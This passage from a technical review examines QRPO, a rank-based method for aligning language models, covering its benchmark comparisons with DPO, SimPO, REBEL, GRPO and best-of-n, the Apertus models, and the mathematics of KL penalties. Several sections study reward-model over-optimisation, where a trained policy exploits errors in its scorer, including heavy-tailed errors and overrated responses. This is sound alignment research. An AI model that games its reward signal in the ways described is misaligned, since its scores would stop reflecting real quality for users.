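The training data also differed in that comparison. QRPO's chosen model trained on UltraFeedback's own responses, after the supervised round, whereas the chosen DPO and SimPO models trained on responses from the starting model. When DPO and SimPO did train on UltraFeedback's responses, they always used the dataset's GPT-4 preference labels, whereas QRPO used ArmoRM's scores. This difference may explain part of the ten-point gap between QRPO and DPO. It is unlikely to explain all of it, because REBEL also trained on UltraFeedback's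 responses with ArmoRM's scores, and did worse than when it trained on responses from the starting model.

DPO might also have done better with a smaller β, since its chosen Llama models both used 0.01, the lowest of the three values tested. The same is true of QRPO on Magpie-Air, where its chosen models used its lowest value, 0.0003. SimPO's margin stayed at 0.5 throughout to keep the search budgets equal. In their own study, Meng and colleagues had searched four times as many settings for SimPO as for DPO, which Matrenok and colleagues criticise as unfair to DPO.

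### Programming problems

The programming test used problems from LeetCode, a website where programmers practise for job interviews. The reward was the share of test cases that a program passed, with up to 100 cases per problem. The team first fine-tuned Llama on correct solutions. Then, for each of about 2,600 training problems, they sampled 20 programs and grouped them at random into ten pairs. QRPO ranked each program among the 20 for its problem.

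There were about 110 problems for choosing the checkpoint and about the same number for the final test. The table gives the average percentage of test cases passed.

| Method | Validation problems | Test problems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model | 20.6 | 20.9 ± 0.5 |
| Fine-tuned on correct solutions | 21.5 | 18.8 ± 1.1 |
| SimPO | 28.0 | 22.3 ± 1.4 |
| REBEL | 30.1 | 26.1 ± 1.8 |
| DPO | 31.7 | 30.2 ± 1.4 |
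| QRPO | 31.6 | 32.7 ± 1.0 |

QRPO's 2.5-point lead over DPO on the test problems is weak evidence that it is better, since DPO led by 0.1 points on the validation problems. The error bars cover only repeated sampling on the same problems, and with 110 problems, the choice of problems also matters. SimPO scored almost six points lower on the test set than on the validation set, but some drop is expected because the team chose the checkpoint that did best on the validation set.

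Matrenok and colleagues attribute QRPO's result to the information lost when pass rates are converted into preferences. REBEL's result does not fit this explanation well, because REBEL did worse than DPO even though it uses the size of the difference between two pass rates.

Pass rates also produce ties, which the derivation of QRPO does not account for. If all 20 programs for a problem fail every test, each scores no lower than the others, so the published formula gives each a quantile reward of 1. QRPO then raises the probability of these failed programs. The starting model passed only a fifth of the test cases, so the training set probably contained such problems. The paper does not say whether the team removed them.

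### Length bias

Models trained on preferences tend to write longer responses, because people and reward models often rate longer responses higher even when they are no better. To check for this bias, the team used the *implicit reward*, β log( π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x) ). Apart from a constant for each prompt, this is the reward for which the trained policy would be optimal. If it rises with length, training has shifted the policy towards longer responses.

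For each algorithm's best Llama model on Magpie-Air, the researchers plotted the implicit reward of test responses against their length relative to the reference model's responses to the same prompts. They used relative length so that a question that needs a long answer would not count as bias. DPO's implicit reward rose with length. SimPO's responses were shorter than DPO's on average, but its implicit reward rose just as steeply. QRPO and REBEL showed no such trend.

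Matrenok and colleagues conjecture that the reward signal explains the difference. ArmoRM's developers trained it to counteract length bias, and QRPO and REBEL learn from its scores directly. Converting scores to preferences could bring the bias back. If the longer response wins nine of ten comparisons by 0.01 each and loses the other by 0.09, the average difference in score is zero, but nine of the ten preference labels favour the longer response.

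The conjecture has a weakness that the paper does not discuss. On Magpie-Air, QRPO used only one reference response per prompt, so its quantile reward was 1 if the training response scored at least as high as that response and 0 otherwise. This reward contained no more information about the size of the gap than a preference label does. In the example, it would favour the longer response nine times in ten. Something else must explain at least part of QRPO's result, possibly the squared-error loss it shares with REBEL.

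QRPO's responses could still be long despite the lack of a trend. With Llama on UltraFeedback, its answers must often have been longer than GPT-4 Turbo's, because its plain win rate on AlpacaEval was 16 points above its length-controlled rate. This was the widest such gap of any trained model in the comparison.

### Reference samples and β

In tests with Llama on Magpie-Air, the reward rose steadily with the number of reference responses when the training responses came from the starting model. Adding reference responses hardly helped when training used the dataset's own responses, which ranked higher.

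Which source of training data worked better depended on β. At β = 0.1, training on responses from the starting model gave a higher reward than training on the dataset's responses, even with fairly few reference responses. At β = 0.003, the dataset's responses gave the highest reward of all, and responses from the starting model needed many reference responses to come close. This fits with QRPO's noise growing as β falls, because the same error in an estimated quantile shifts a response's target log-ratio 33 times as far at β = 0.003 as at β = 0.1.

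The main comparison contains an example of this failure. For Mistral on UltraFeedback, QRPO used three reference responses and β of 0.003 or less. When it trained on random pairs of the model's own responses, none of the nine combinations of learning rate and β produced a checkpoint better than the starting point. DPO raised the reward from 0.1349 to 0.1458 in the same setting. QRPO also failed to improve the model after the supervised round. SimPO failed to improve in one setting too, with Llama on Magpie-Air's responses.

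In early experiments, sampling the reference responses at a lower temperature made them less varied, and the trained model did worse. The final runs used a temperature of 1, which draws from the reference model's actual distribution, as the theory requires.

### Falling probabilities and late collapse

Every QRPO chat run in the main comparison used β = 0.003 or less. At such small values, even the preferred responses lose probability, and the team saw models improve at first and then get sharply worse.

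The settings of the best Magpie-Air model for Llama, β = 0.0003 with one reference response, suggest why. At the start of training, a response that beats the reference response gets an upward push of 0.0024, and one that loses gets a downward push of 0.998, about 400 times as strong. Training therefore consists almost entirely of making losing responses less likely. QRPO's loss stops pushing a losing response down only at a log-ratio of about −3,300. In a 500-token response, each token would have to become more than 700 times less likely. No useful model could reach that point, so in practice the downward push never ends.

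The chosen QRPO models for Llama came from early in training, after 160 of 764 updates on Magpie-Air and 100 of 476 on UltraFeedback. The chosen DPO and SimPO models for Llama on Magpie-Air also came from update 160. Someone therefore has to decide when to stop training. Matrenok and colleagues found that DPO's training loss and similar statistics did not reliably predict response quality, so they had to sample responses from each checkpoint and score them. This meant that even an offline method needed to generate some responses during the search for a good model.

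### What the experiments left out

The team did not compare QRPO with PPO or GRPO, or train it on fresh samples from the policy, and they name both as open questions. QRPO's results against DPO do not show how it would compare with PPO or GRPO. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* cites studies in which carefully tuned PPO, trained on fresh samples, matched or beat DPO on difficult tasks.

The comparison also omits the two earlier methods closest to QRPO, KTO and DRO, which both learn from single responses. Matrenok and colleagues left out KTO because it departs from the KL-regularised objective and because Meng and colleagues had found it weaker than DPO and SimPO. They left out DRO because it trains a second network and has no public implementation. DRO minimises the same squared error as QRPO but learns the normalising term, Z, which QRPO knows exactly. Comparing the two would have been the most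 direct test of whether knowing Z exactly helps, and without it the experiments don't show how much of QRPO's performance comes from the exact Z.

The QRPO team tested no model with more than 8 billion parameters. It also did not measure whether training for chat damaged other abilities, such as mathematics, despite its own warning about small values of β. The developers of Apertus, a family of open Swiss models, later ran a comparison at 70 billion parameters.

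A search found no later work outside Apertus that independently replicates these results or reports its own figures for QRPO as a baseline. The published code covers all four methods, so others could repeat the comparison. Comparing figures from separate papers is a poor substitute, because AlpacaEval does not prescribe how to sample a model's answers. For the same Llama 3 model, one team always took the most probable token, with a penalty for repetition, while another tried different temperatures and reported results at 0.9.

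Li, Leng and colleagues continue work on the problem QRPO addresses in *Reward Alignment Optimization*, which also uses a reward model to set a target probability for each response and trains the policy offline towards those targets. They developed the method because DPO can make preferred responses less likely when the KL constraint is weak, as QRPO also did at small β.

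## What the KL penalty controls, and what it does not

The main setting that controls how far the ideal policy moves from the reference model is the number of groups K in Quark, the number of samples n in best-of-n distillation, and the coefficient β in QRPO. Ranks are uniformly distributed for every prompt, so one can compare the three ideal policies at equal KL divergence without knowing anything about the reward.

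### Three targets at one KL budget

Keeping only the top fifth of responses gives a reverse KL of log 5, or about 1.61, and an average quantile reward of 0.90, halfway between 0.8 and 1.

For best-of-n, the KL formula log n − (n − 1)/n gives 1.61 at n ≈ 12.5, where the average quantile reward n/(n + 1) is 0.926.

QRPO's ideal policy multiplies each reference probability by exp(u/β)/Z, where u is the quantile reward. When β is small, its average quantile reward is very nearly 1 − β and its KL is very nearly log(1/β) − 1. Setting the KL to log 5 gives β = 1/(5e), or 0.0736, and an average of 0.926. (The rule n = 1/β + 1 would pair this β with n = 14.6, but that rule assumes a log-quantile reward and doesn't match the two policies' KL.)

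| | Top fifth | Best of 12.5 | Exponential, β = 0.0736 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average quantile reward | 0.900 | 0.926 | 0.926 |
| Share from the bottom 80% | 0% | 6% | 7% |
| Share from the top 5% | 25% | 47% | 49% |
| Share from the top 1% | 5% | 12% | 13% |
| Largest factor on any response | 5 | 12.5 | 13.6 |
| Average raw reward, if normal | 1.40 | 1.65 | 1.67 |

The last row gives standard deviations above the reference model's average.

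As in the earlier comparison with best-of-4, gradual weighting yields a greater improvement than a cut-off for the same KL divergence, because a cut-off gives the same weight to responses at the 81st and 99th percentiles.

At β = 0.0736, the exponential policy maximises the average quantile reward minus β times the KL. No policy with the same KL can have a higher average quantile reward, because its penalty would be the same and its total would then exceed the maximum. The average for best-of-n at this KL is only 0.0002 lower.

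The best method is different if raw reward is what matters. For normally distributed rewards, the policy that maximizes raw reward at this KL averages 1.79 standard deviations above the reference model, compared with 1.67 for exponential weighting of ranks. That policy's average quantile reward is 0.898, slightly below that of the top fifth. If the raw scores are exactly right, using ranks therefore loses about 7 per cent of the possible gain here.

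*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) proves that, for continuous rewards, best-of-n and the raw-reward optimum are identical exactly when the rewards have a ceiling and the probability of scoring below a given level falls exponentially with distance from that ceiling. The raw reward is then a rescaled log-quantile. The paper also shows that the divergence per token between the two policies approaches zero as outputs grow longer, even when each token depends on earlier ones, though the divergence over the whole response could still grow. This second proof requires a reward that adds up over neighbouring stretches of text.

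### Why β carries over between tasks

With quantile rewards, β = 0.1 gives a target KL of 1.3 on every prompt. With raw rewards that follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the target KL is σ²/(2β²), so the same β gives a KL of 0.5 for a reward model whose scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, and 450 for one whose scores have a standard deviation of 3. A β that works for one of these reward models won't work for the other. Matrenok and colleagues list being able to reuse β across tasks as an advantage of QRPO, and note that DPO shares it.

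Under raw rewards, the policy changes most on prompts where scores differ widely, and hardly at all where every response scores about the same. By the same formula, ranking gives every prompt in a dataset the same KL budget. This helps if the difference in spread is an accident of the reward model, but it hurts if the scores on one prompt separate safe advice from dangerous advice while those on another reflect trivial differences in wording, because the policy will then change just as much on the second prompt as on the first.

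The target policy carries over, but training may not reach it, and the same β may not give the best model on every task. The KL also covers the whole response, so the same budget allows a much smaller change per token in a 1,000-token response than in a 10-token one.

### The reward–KL frontier

For raw rewards, one can ask how much average reward any policy could gain at each KL. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, derive this limit from the closed-form optimum. The log-ratio of the optimal policy to the reference model is r/β − log Z. Averaging it over the optimal policy's responses gives the reverse KL, and averaging it over the reference model's responses gives minus the forward KL. Subtracting one average from the other cancels log Z and leaves

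gain in average reward = β × (reverse KL + forward KL)

In the exponential example above, the two divergences are 1.61 and 4.19. Multiplying their sum by 0.0736 gives 0.426, the rise from 0.5 to 0.926.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues present this as disproving the older view that reward grows with the square root of the KL. They overstate the conflict, because β changes along the frontier. For normally distributed rewards, their formula reduces to the square-root law, σ√(2·KL).

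The limit can be estimated before training from the reference model's scored samples. The team drew 10,000 responses per prompt on a summarisation task with a 1-billion-parameter model and a safety task with a 7-billion-parameter model. Best-of-n was on or near the estimated limit at every KL tested. PPO and GRPO stayed well below it, even though the team searched many settings and reported the best run of each method.

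In a calculation with normally distributed rewards, best-of-n reaches 91 to 94 per cent of the maximum gain for every n from 2 to 1,000, which agrees with the best-of-n result. This is evidence that best-of-n is a good target for distillation, but a model trained towards that target may not reach it. The team tested neither a distilled model nor QRPO.

The frontier also measures the reward used for optimisation, which may differ from true quality. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, PPO likewise used far more KL than best-of-n but reached a higher peak gold score, the stand-in for human judgement. Some changes to a policy increase KL without affecting quality, so equal KL is a poor basis for comparing algorithms.

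### When more optimisation makes the model worse

The same experiment gives formulas for the rise and fall of the gold score. With d for the square root of the KL, and constants a and b that depend on the reward model and the method, they are

best-of-n: d(a − b·d)

PPO: d(a − b·log d)

The OpenAI team chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000 and tested it up to n = 60,000, where the KL is about 10. Training the proxy reward model on more preference data improved gold scores and reduced over-optimisation.

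Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so converting them to ranks would not have changed its results. It still over-optimised, so extreme score values cannot be the only cause of over-optimisation, and using ranks cannot fully prevent it.

Methods without a separate reward model have the same problem. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues trained Pythia models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC at seven values of β. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. For all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL grew. Runs with a small β did best after a quarter of the data and then got worse. The 1-billion-parameter model declined almost at once, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with IPO hardly declined.

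IPO also ended at a lower KL than DPO for the same β, perhaps because its squared-error loss has a fixed target. QRPO's loss also has a fixed target, but its runs at small β still collapsed late, so a fixed target alone does not prevent collapse.

How much KL is safe depends on how good the reward model is. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* models this as choosing among responses whose true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution. With M comparisons to learn from, the gain in true reward is at most

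σ√( 2 · min( KL, log(1 + 2pM) ) )

where p is the share of all responses that could answer a given prompt. Beyond a KL of roughly log(pM), further optimisation gains nothing. Since the KL of best-of-n is close to log n − 1, this suggests that n can grow at most in proportion to M. The paper's matching construction guarantees near-optimal gains only up to about the square root of M.

To test the dependence on M, the MIT team trained proxy reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model. The peak gold score closely followed the square root of log M, which explained 99.2 per cent of the variation for the smallest proxy. Log M itself explained 99.0 per cent, too close to tell which relationship is right for that proxy. Under either one, extra comparisons help much less as M grows. The theory assumes the best possible use of the comparisons, so it predicts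 that true reward levels off, but it does not explain why true reward falls in practice.

### Training without the penalty

In PPO and Quark, the KL penalty is an optional extra term. The OpenAI team set it to zero in all their PPO runs except those that tested it. In those tests, a larger penalty made the gold score level off earlier, at a point that a run without the penalty also passed through, so the penalty worked like early stopping. At a given KL, it raised the proxy score but not the gold score, so the gap between them widened.

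The team warn that this result may be sensitive to their settings. PPO's clipping also limits each step, so these runs were still constrained. Removing Quark's penalty likewise made little difference, but its coefficient was too small to matter much in theory. The ALT team dropped the penalty for summarisation but kept it for toxicity. These results suggest that early stopping or clipping can provide much of the penalty's restraint, but they don't show that a policy can safely move arbitrarily far from its starting point.

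DPO and QRPO offer no such choice, because β is part of what the policy learns to match.

### Reward errors with heavy tails

A KL penalty can fail even when the policy stays very close to the reference model. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) splits the reward into true quality plus an error and considers the case where the error is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of an error above a given size falls more slowly than any exponential as that size grows.

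Suppose that, for any t above 1, the reference model's reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³. One response in 10¹⁸ then scores above a million. Suppose also that a new policy writes such responses once in 10,000 times and otherwise behaves like the reference model. These responses have an average reward of 1.5 million, so they raise the policy's average reward by about 150, but its reverse KL from the reference model is only 0.003. If the huge scores are errors, the higher average reward doesn't benefit users, because the other 9,999 responses in 10,000 are unchanged.

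Kwa and colleagues prove that this holds for heavy-tailed rewards in general. For any average reward and any KL above zero, some policy achieves both. Neither a KL penalty nor a KL cap rules out such policies, though training may not find them. If the errors are instead light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, lowering β raises true quality without limit.

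They tested two reward models for heavy tails. The scores of 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model looked roughly normal. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. Producing the best sequence 1 per cent of the time would have added 13 nats of KL and raised the reward by less than 0.03. Heavy tails are therefore an unlikely explanation for over-optimisation in models like these, though the search could have missed sequences with higher scores.

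Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors in the scores depend on quality. In their example, only mediocre responses, those within one standard deviation of the average, have noisy scores, so the highest scores go almost entirely to mediocre responses. They state that true quality approaches exactly the average as selection becomes stricter. A direct calculation gives a limit of one standard deviation above average, but either way, quality stops improving.

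### What a bounded reward prevents

Ranking closes the low-KL route. For any reward and any positive number t, a general inequality used in the MIT paper's proof gives

gain ≤ KL/t + (1/t) · log E_ref[ exp( t(r − μ) ) ]

where μ is the reference model's average reward. For a reward between 0 and 1, a standard result called Hoeffding's lemma limits the last term to t/8. Choosing t = √(8·KL) then gives

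gain ≤ √(KL/2)

For quantile rewards, which are evenly spread between 0 and 1, the limit on the increase in average reward tightens to √(KL/6). At a KL of 0.003, the average can rise from 0.5 to at most about 0.52. The policy in the heavy-tailed example reaches only 0.50005, because even a score of a million becomes a quantile reward of at most 1.

The conversion has to happen before averaging. Kwa and colleagues show that bounding the *average* reward makes matters worse, because once the average is high, reducing the KL is the only way left to improve the objective. They also warn that bounding a reward discards information when the extreme values are real. For example, a stock-trading agent with bounded rewards has no more incentive to avoid a ruinous loss than a large one.

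### The overrated response stays on top

Ranking limits how much an error in the score can count, but a response that wrongly gets the highest score still gets the highest rank. Kwa and colleagues prove that keeping only responses above a reward threshold also fails when errors are independent of true quality and have much heavier tails than true quality does. As the threshold rises, the average true quality of the selected responses falls back to that of the reference model. The result also applies to conditioning on a top quantile group, because a threshold selects the same responses whether it is expressed as a score or a rank.

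A simple case shows the same pattern. Suppose true quality is normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The reward model scores it correctly except for one response in 1,000, chosen at random, which gets a random score close to 100 whatever its quality. Best-of-n then gives these averages:

| n | Reverse KL | Quantile reward | True quality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.909 | 1.52 |
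| 100 | 3.6 | 0.990 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.999 | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | 0.9999 | 0.00 |

The quantile reward keeps rising while true quality rises and then collapses. Replacing 100 with a million would not change any number in the table.

Ranking still helps a great deal here. With raw rewards, 96 per cent of the optimal policy's responses are already overrated at β = 10, while the correctly scored responses improve by only 0.1 standard deviations. Lowering β to 1 would improve the correctly scored responses by a full standard deviation, but the policy would almost never produce them. With ranks, only the frequency of the error matters, not its size, so the policy can improve as long as n stays well below 1,000.

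Nobody knows that frequency in advance, and neither the KL nor the quantile reward shows when the policy has passed the peak. Repeated training makes it easy to pass the peak without noticing. Ten rounds of best-of-2, with ranks recomputed each round, amount to best-of-1,024, which is well past the peak in this example.

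## The Apertus models and right-or-wrong rewards, 2025 to 2026

The QRPO tests described so far used models of 8 billion parameters or fewer. The Apertus project, which develops open language models at EPFL, ETH Zurich and the Swiss supercomputing centre CSCS, used the method on a model with 70 billion. *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes the first two Apertus models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, which the project released in September 2025 along with their code, training recipes and intermediate checkpoints. The three people who wrote the QRPO paper all took part. Simon Matrenok and Skander Moalla worked on the stages after pretraining, and Caglar Gulcehre was an adviser, so Apertus is not an independent test of QRPO.

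### Two scorers, one scale

Hernández-Cano and colleagues chose QRPO over PPO, GRPO and DPO for much the same reasons its developers had given. They also liked that QRPO needs a scorer only to rank the responses, because they wanted to use two different scorers.

The prompts came mostly from the preference data of OLMo 2, another open model. Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, sorted them into ordinary prompts and ideologically controversial ones, such as questions about economic policy. Its labels matched those of human volunteers 73 per cent of the time. The volunteers agreed with each other on only 66 per cent of comparisons, so the boundary between the two kinds is vague. Including some contested prompts from other collections, the final set had 380,537 ordinary prompts and 72,698 controversial ones.

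Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model trained on 26 million preference pairs, scored responses to ordinary prompts. For controversial prompts, Qwen3-32B acted as a judge and rated each response from 1 to 9 by how well it followed the Swiss AI Charter. The Apertus team had written this charter based on Swiss constitutional values. Its eleven principles include preventing harm and keeping humans in control. The team then surveyed 163 Swiss residents, and 97 per cent of the non-neutral answers agreed that chatbots should follow the principle in question.

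The team averaged the nine whole numbers on the scale, weighted by the probability the judge gave to each, because using whole-number scores would produce many ties, which cause problems for any method based on ranks. If the judge gives 7 a probability of 60 per cent and 8 a probability of 40 per cent, the response scores 7.4, while a split of 90 to 10 gives 7.1. In a check on responses that a language model had deliberately made worse step by step, comparing two responses directly worked slightly better than scoring them one at a time. The judge therefore also compared the five highest-scoring responses to each prompt with one another. QRPO can use the resulting order without scores.

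The reward model's scores and the judge's ratings have different units, but with quantile rewards the same β could work for both kinds of prompt.

### Training on the extremes

For each ordinary prompt, the fine-tuned Apertus model wrote ten responses, which were the reference sample for the ranks, and five other models wrote eleven between them. The team picked two responses to train on, one that scored higher than all ten Apertus responses and one that scored below their 20th percentile. Early experiments had shown that the quality of the training responses mattered little within a reasonable range, with a slight advantage for the extremes.

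The better response in each pair therefore has an estimated quantile reward of 1, and the worse one has at most 0.2. The better response is above QRPO's threshold at every β, whereas the average preferred response in the earlier tests was not above it when β was small.

Because the rewards in QRPO's training data were always near one end of the scale or the other, they gave it little more information than a preference label would. When Hernández-Cano and colleagues compared QRPO with DPO on the same pairs, they were therefore mainly comparing two loss functions.

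The Apertus team tested QRPO and DPO with and without length normalisation, which helped both. The two methods did about equally well at 8 billion parameters, and QRPO did better at 70 billion. The report and its conference version, *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2026), both state this result in a sentence without scores, so the lead at 70 billion parameters could be large or barely measurable. The result is some evidence that QRPO works at that size, but weak evidence that it works better than DPO.

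### Dividing β by the length

The length-normalised loss divides β by |y|, the response's length in tokens, wherever β appears, including in Z. With β = 5, β/|y| averaged about 0.03 in the Apertus data. The table shows the loss's targets at different response lengths. The last two columns give the fall in a typical token's probability for a response at the 10th percentile, first with normalisation and then with a fixed β of 0.03.

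| Length in tokens | β/\|y\| | Threshold | Factor for the top response | Fall per token, normalised | Fall per token, β = 0.03 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.850 | 20 | 14% | 23% |
| 500 | 0.01 | 0.954 | 100 | 16% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 0.005 | 0.974 | 200 | 16% | 3% |

With a fixed β, the target change per token is much smaller in long responses than in short ones. Length normalisation makes the target about the same at every length. It also divides each response's gradient by its length, which stops long responses from dominating a batch.

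The tradeoff is that a response's rank alone no longer determines whether training favours it. At the 90th percentile, a 100-token response is above its threshold and becomes more likely, but a 500-token response is below its threshold and becomes less likely.

Hernández-Cano and colleagues write that they also changed β inside Z to keep the loss correct. Strictly, each prompt has only one Z, and the target probabilities must sum to one across responses of all lengths. The sum is exactly one if rank and length are unrelated, but only approximately one when longer responses tend to rank higher, as they often do with learned reward models. The approximation is good when β/|y| is small, because the targets then put nearly all the probability on the top few per cent of responses, and only a change in the mix of lengths among those responses can move the sum away from one.

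### Apertus 1.5

The benchmark scores of the finished models reflect every stage of training, so they do not show what QRPO contributed. The scores also reveal a weakness in mathematics. The 70-billion-parameter Apertus solved 77.6 per cent of the school problems in GSM8K, while the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 solved 88.2 per cent. Hernández-Cano and colleagues point out that most of the competing models, unlike Apertus, had gone through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether an answer is right.

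Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) added this stage in the next version, Apertus 1.5, described in *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners*. They trained the model on 349,300 prompts, mostly in mathematics, programming, instruction following and logical puzzles. A program earned a reward only if it passed every test, whereas QRPO's programming experiment had used the share of tests passed as the reward.

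The next stage was alignment with DPO. The 70-billion-parameter model first trained on a fixed set of pairs (offline DPO). Both models then trained with *online* DPO, which makes pairs from the current policy's responses. For each prompt, the policy generates 12 responses, or eight for the larger model. A judge scores them for helpfulness, and the best and worst become the pair. Only the order of the scores matters here, so online DPO is also a rank-based method. It resembles BoNBoN, but samples from the current policy instead of the reference model.

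Xu and colleagues explain that the larger model had an extra offline stage because online DPO alone had made its responses short and brittle. They do not discuss QRPO when explaining these choices, so the switch to DPO is not evidence about which method works better.

One of Xu and colleagues' experiments is relevant to QRPO, because both the original QRPO study and the first Apertus models used training responses collected in advance. They applied different combinations of later training stages to the fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model. IFEval and Multi-IF measure how reliably a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit.

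| Training after supervised fine-tuning | IFEval | Multi-IF |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 80.2 | 74.0 |
| Offline DPO | 80.0 | 77.2 |
| Online DPO | 86.1 | 81.4 |
| Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | 85.8 | 83.0 |
| Reinforcement learning, then online DPO | 89.6 | 84.5 |

Offline DPO did not improve the IFEval score, while online DPO raised it by almost six points. Online DPO did as well as reinforcement learning on this test, although its judge never checked whether a response obeyed the constraints. Xu and colleagues attribute the gain to training on the policy's own samples, but the two versions of DPO also used different judges and β settings, so the source of the samples may not explain the whole difference. Still, a method trained only on fixed data may be missing a substantial gain, and nobody has yet reported whether QRPO would benefit from fresh samples as DPO did.

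Apertus 1.5 still learns the charter, but through self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), which does not rank responses. The policy writes a response, and a judge given the charter writes advice on improving it. The same policy then recalculates the probability of every token in its response with the advice added to the prompt, and training moves the policy towards these new probabilities when the prompt does not include the advice. Only the smaller model's released version was trained with SDPO. Early runs made the larger model worse at mathematics, which Xu and colleagues later traced to a mismatch in how two training stages split text into tokens.

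### Ranking when answers are right or wrong

Verifiable rewards are attractive because a program that checks an answer against a known solution is much harder to exploit than a reward model. But these rewards often have only two values, and QRPO's constant Z assumes that no two responses get the same reward.

Suppose the reference model answers a prompt correctly with probability p, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A correct answer has a quantile reward u of 1, because no reference response scores higher. A wrong answer has u = 1 − p, because that is the share of reference responses that are also wrong and so score no higher.

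Z is the average of exp(u/β) over the reference model's responses. A share 1 − p of these are wrong and a share p are correct, which gives

Z = (1 − p) · exp( (1 − p)/β ) + p · exp( 1/β )

This depends on p, so it varies by prompt. Matrenok and colleagues treat rewards with few possible values as a separate case, where they estimate this average directly.

Take p = 0.25 and β = 0.1. The two exponentials are e^7.5, or 1,808, and e^10, or 22,026, so

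Z = 0.75 × 1,808 + 0.25 × 22,026 = 6,863

The optimal policy multiplies the probability of each correct answer by 22,026/6,863, or 3.2, and that of each wrong answer by 1,808/6,863, or 0.26. The share of correct answers rises from 25 to 80 per cent.

With QRPO's constant for continuous rewards, 2,203, the target probabilities of the correct answers would add up to an impossible 2.5. The constant does more harm on harder prompts. The threshold at β = 0.1 is 0.77, so when the fraction of correct answers, p, is below 23 per cent, the wrong answers' quantile reward of 1 − p is also above the threshold, and training initially makes them more likely.

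The correct Z removes this fault but leaves another. The two quantile rewards differ by 1 − (1 − p) = p. On a prompt that the reference model solves once in a hundred attempts, a correct answer gets 1 and a wrong answer gets 0.99, so the optimal policy hardly differs from it. The gap is this small because of how ties are counted, and other conventions exist. InfAlign, for instance, counts a tie as half a win. The table compares three conventions with the unranked reward at β = 0.1. The last three columns show the optimal policy's pass rate on prompts where the reference model's pass rate is 1, 25 or 90 per cent.

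| How a tie counts | Wrong answer | Correct answer | Gap | From 1% | From 25% | From 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As a win (QRPO) | 1 − p | 1 | p | 1.1% | 80% | over 99.9% |
| As half a win | (1 − p)/2 | 1 − p/2 | 1/2 | 60% | 98% | 99.9% |
| As a loss | 0 | 1 − p | 1 − p | 99.5% | 99.8% | 96% |
| No ranking | 0 | 1 | 1 | 99.6% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

QRPO's convention for ties gives more weight to prompts the model can already solve, while counting ties as losses gives more weight to those it mostly fails. Counting ties as half a win gives every prompt a gap of one half, which is equivalent to using the original reward and doubling β, so ranking does nothing that changing β would not. This is expected because ranking is meant to give rewards a fixed scale and remove extreme values, and a reward of 0 or 1 already has a fixed scale and no extreme values.

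In practice p must also be estimated from a sample. If the true pass rate is 10 per cent, ten reference responses will all be wrong about a third of the time. The estimate of p is then zero, every response gets a quantile reward of 1, and Z is exp(1/β), so the training target is no change in any response's probability. This is better than the continuous formula, which rewards failed answers in this situation, but a correct answer from a stronger model in the training data gets no credit either. The original 0-or-1 reward errs in the opposite direction. When p is estimated as zero, its Z is 1, and the target is to make the stronger model's answer 22,026 times as likely.

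### Group Relative Policy Optimization

The usual algorithm for such rewards is GRPO, which Shao and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For every prompt, the current policy writes a group of responses. GRPO scores them and gives response i the advantage

Â_i = ( r_i − mean of the group's rewards ) / ( standard deviation of the group's rewards )

Every token in the response gets this advantage in a clipped update like PPO's. If all the responses to a prompt earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the prompt affects the update only through the KL penalty.

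When rewards are 0 or 1 and a share p of the group is correct, the formula gives each correct answer an advantage of √((1 − p)/p) and each wrong one −√(p/(1 − p)). The table lists these advantages beside QRPO's starting pushes at β = 0.1, calculated with the correct Z. The two methods use different units, so values can be compared only within a column.

| Pass rate | GRPO, correct answer | GRPO, wrong answer | QRPO, correct answer | QRPO, wrong answer |
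| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 3.00 | −0.33 | 0.08 | −0.02 |
| 25% | 1.73 | −0.58 | 0.12 | −0.13 |
| 50% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.07 | −0.43 |
| 90% | 0.33 | −3.00 | 0.01 | −0.89 |

GRPO and QRPO both penalize rare mistakes on easy prompts most heavily. On hard prompts, GRPO gives a rare success its largest reward, while QRPO gives it a small one. A developer who wants a model to learn problems it can barely solve therefore has good reason to prefer GRPO's weighting.

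For each prompt, GRPO subtracts the mean reward and divides by the standard deviation, which removes the reward's zero point and units, as ranking does. Unlike ranking, it preserves the relative sizes of the gaps between rewards, so it remains sensitive to outliers. The five responses from the background section show this effect.

| Response | Reward | GRPO advantage | GRPO advantage after ranking |
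| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | −1.2 | −0.82 | −1.41 |
| B | 0.3 | −0.41 | −0.71 |
| C | 0.4 | −0.38 | 0 |
| D | 0.5 | −0.36 | 0.71 |
| E | 9.0 | 1.97 | 1.41 |

E's score pulls the mean up to 1.8, so GRPO makes D less likely even though D is the second-best of the five. Converting the rewards to ranks first makes D more likely and shrinks E's lead. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether the 9.0 accurately reflects E's quality.

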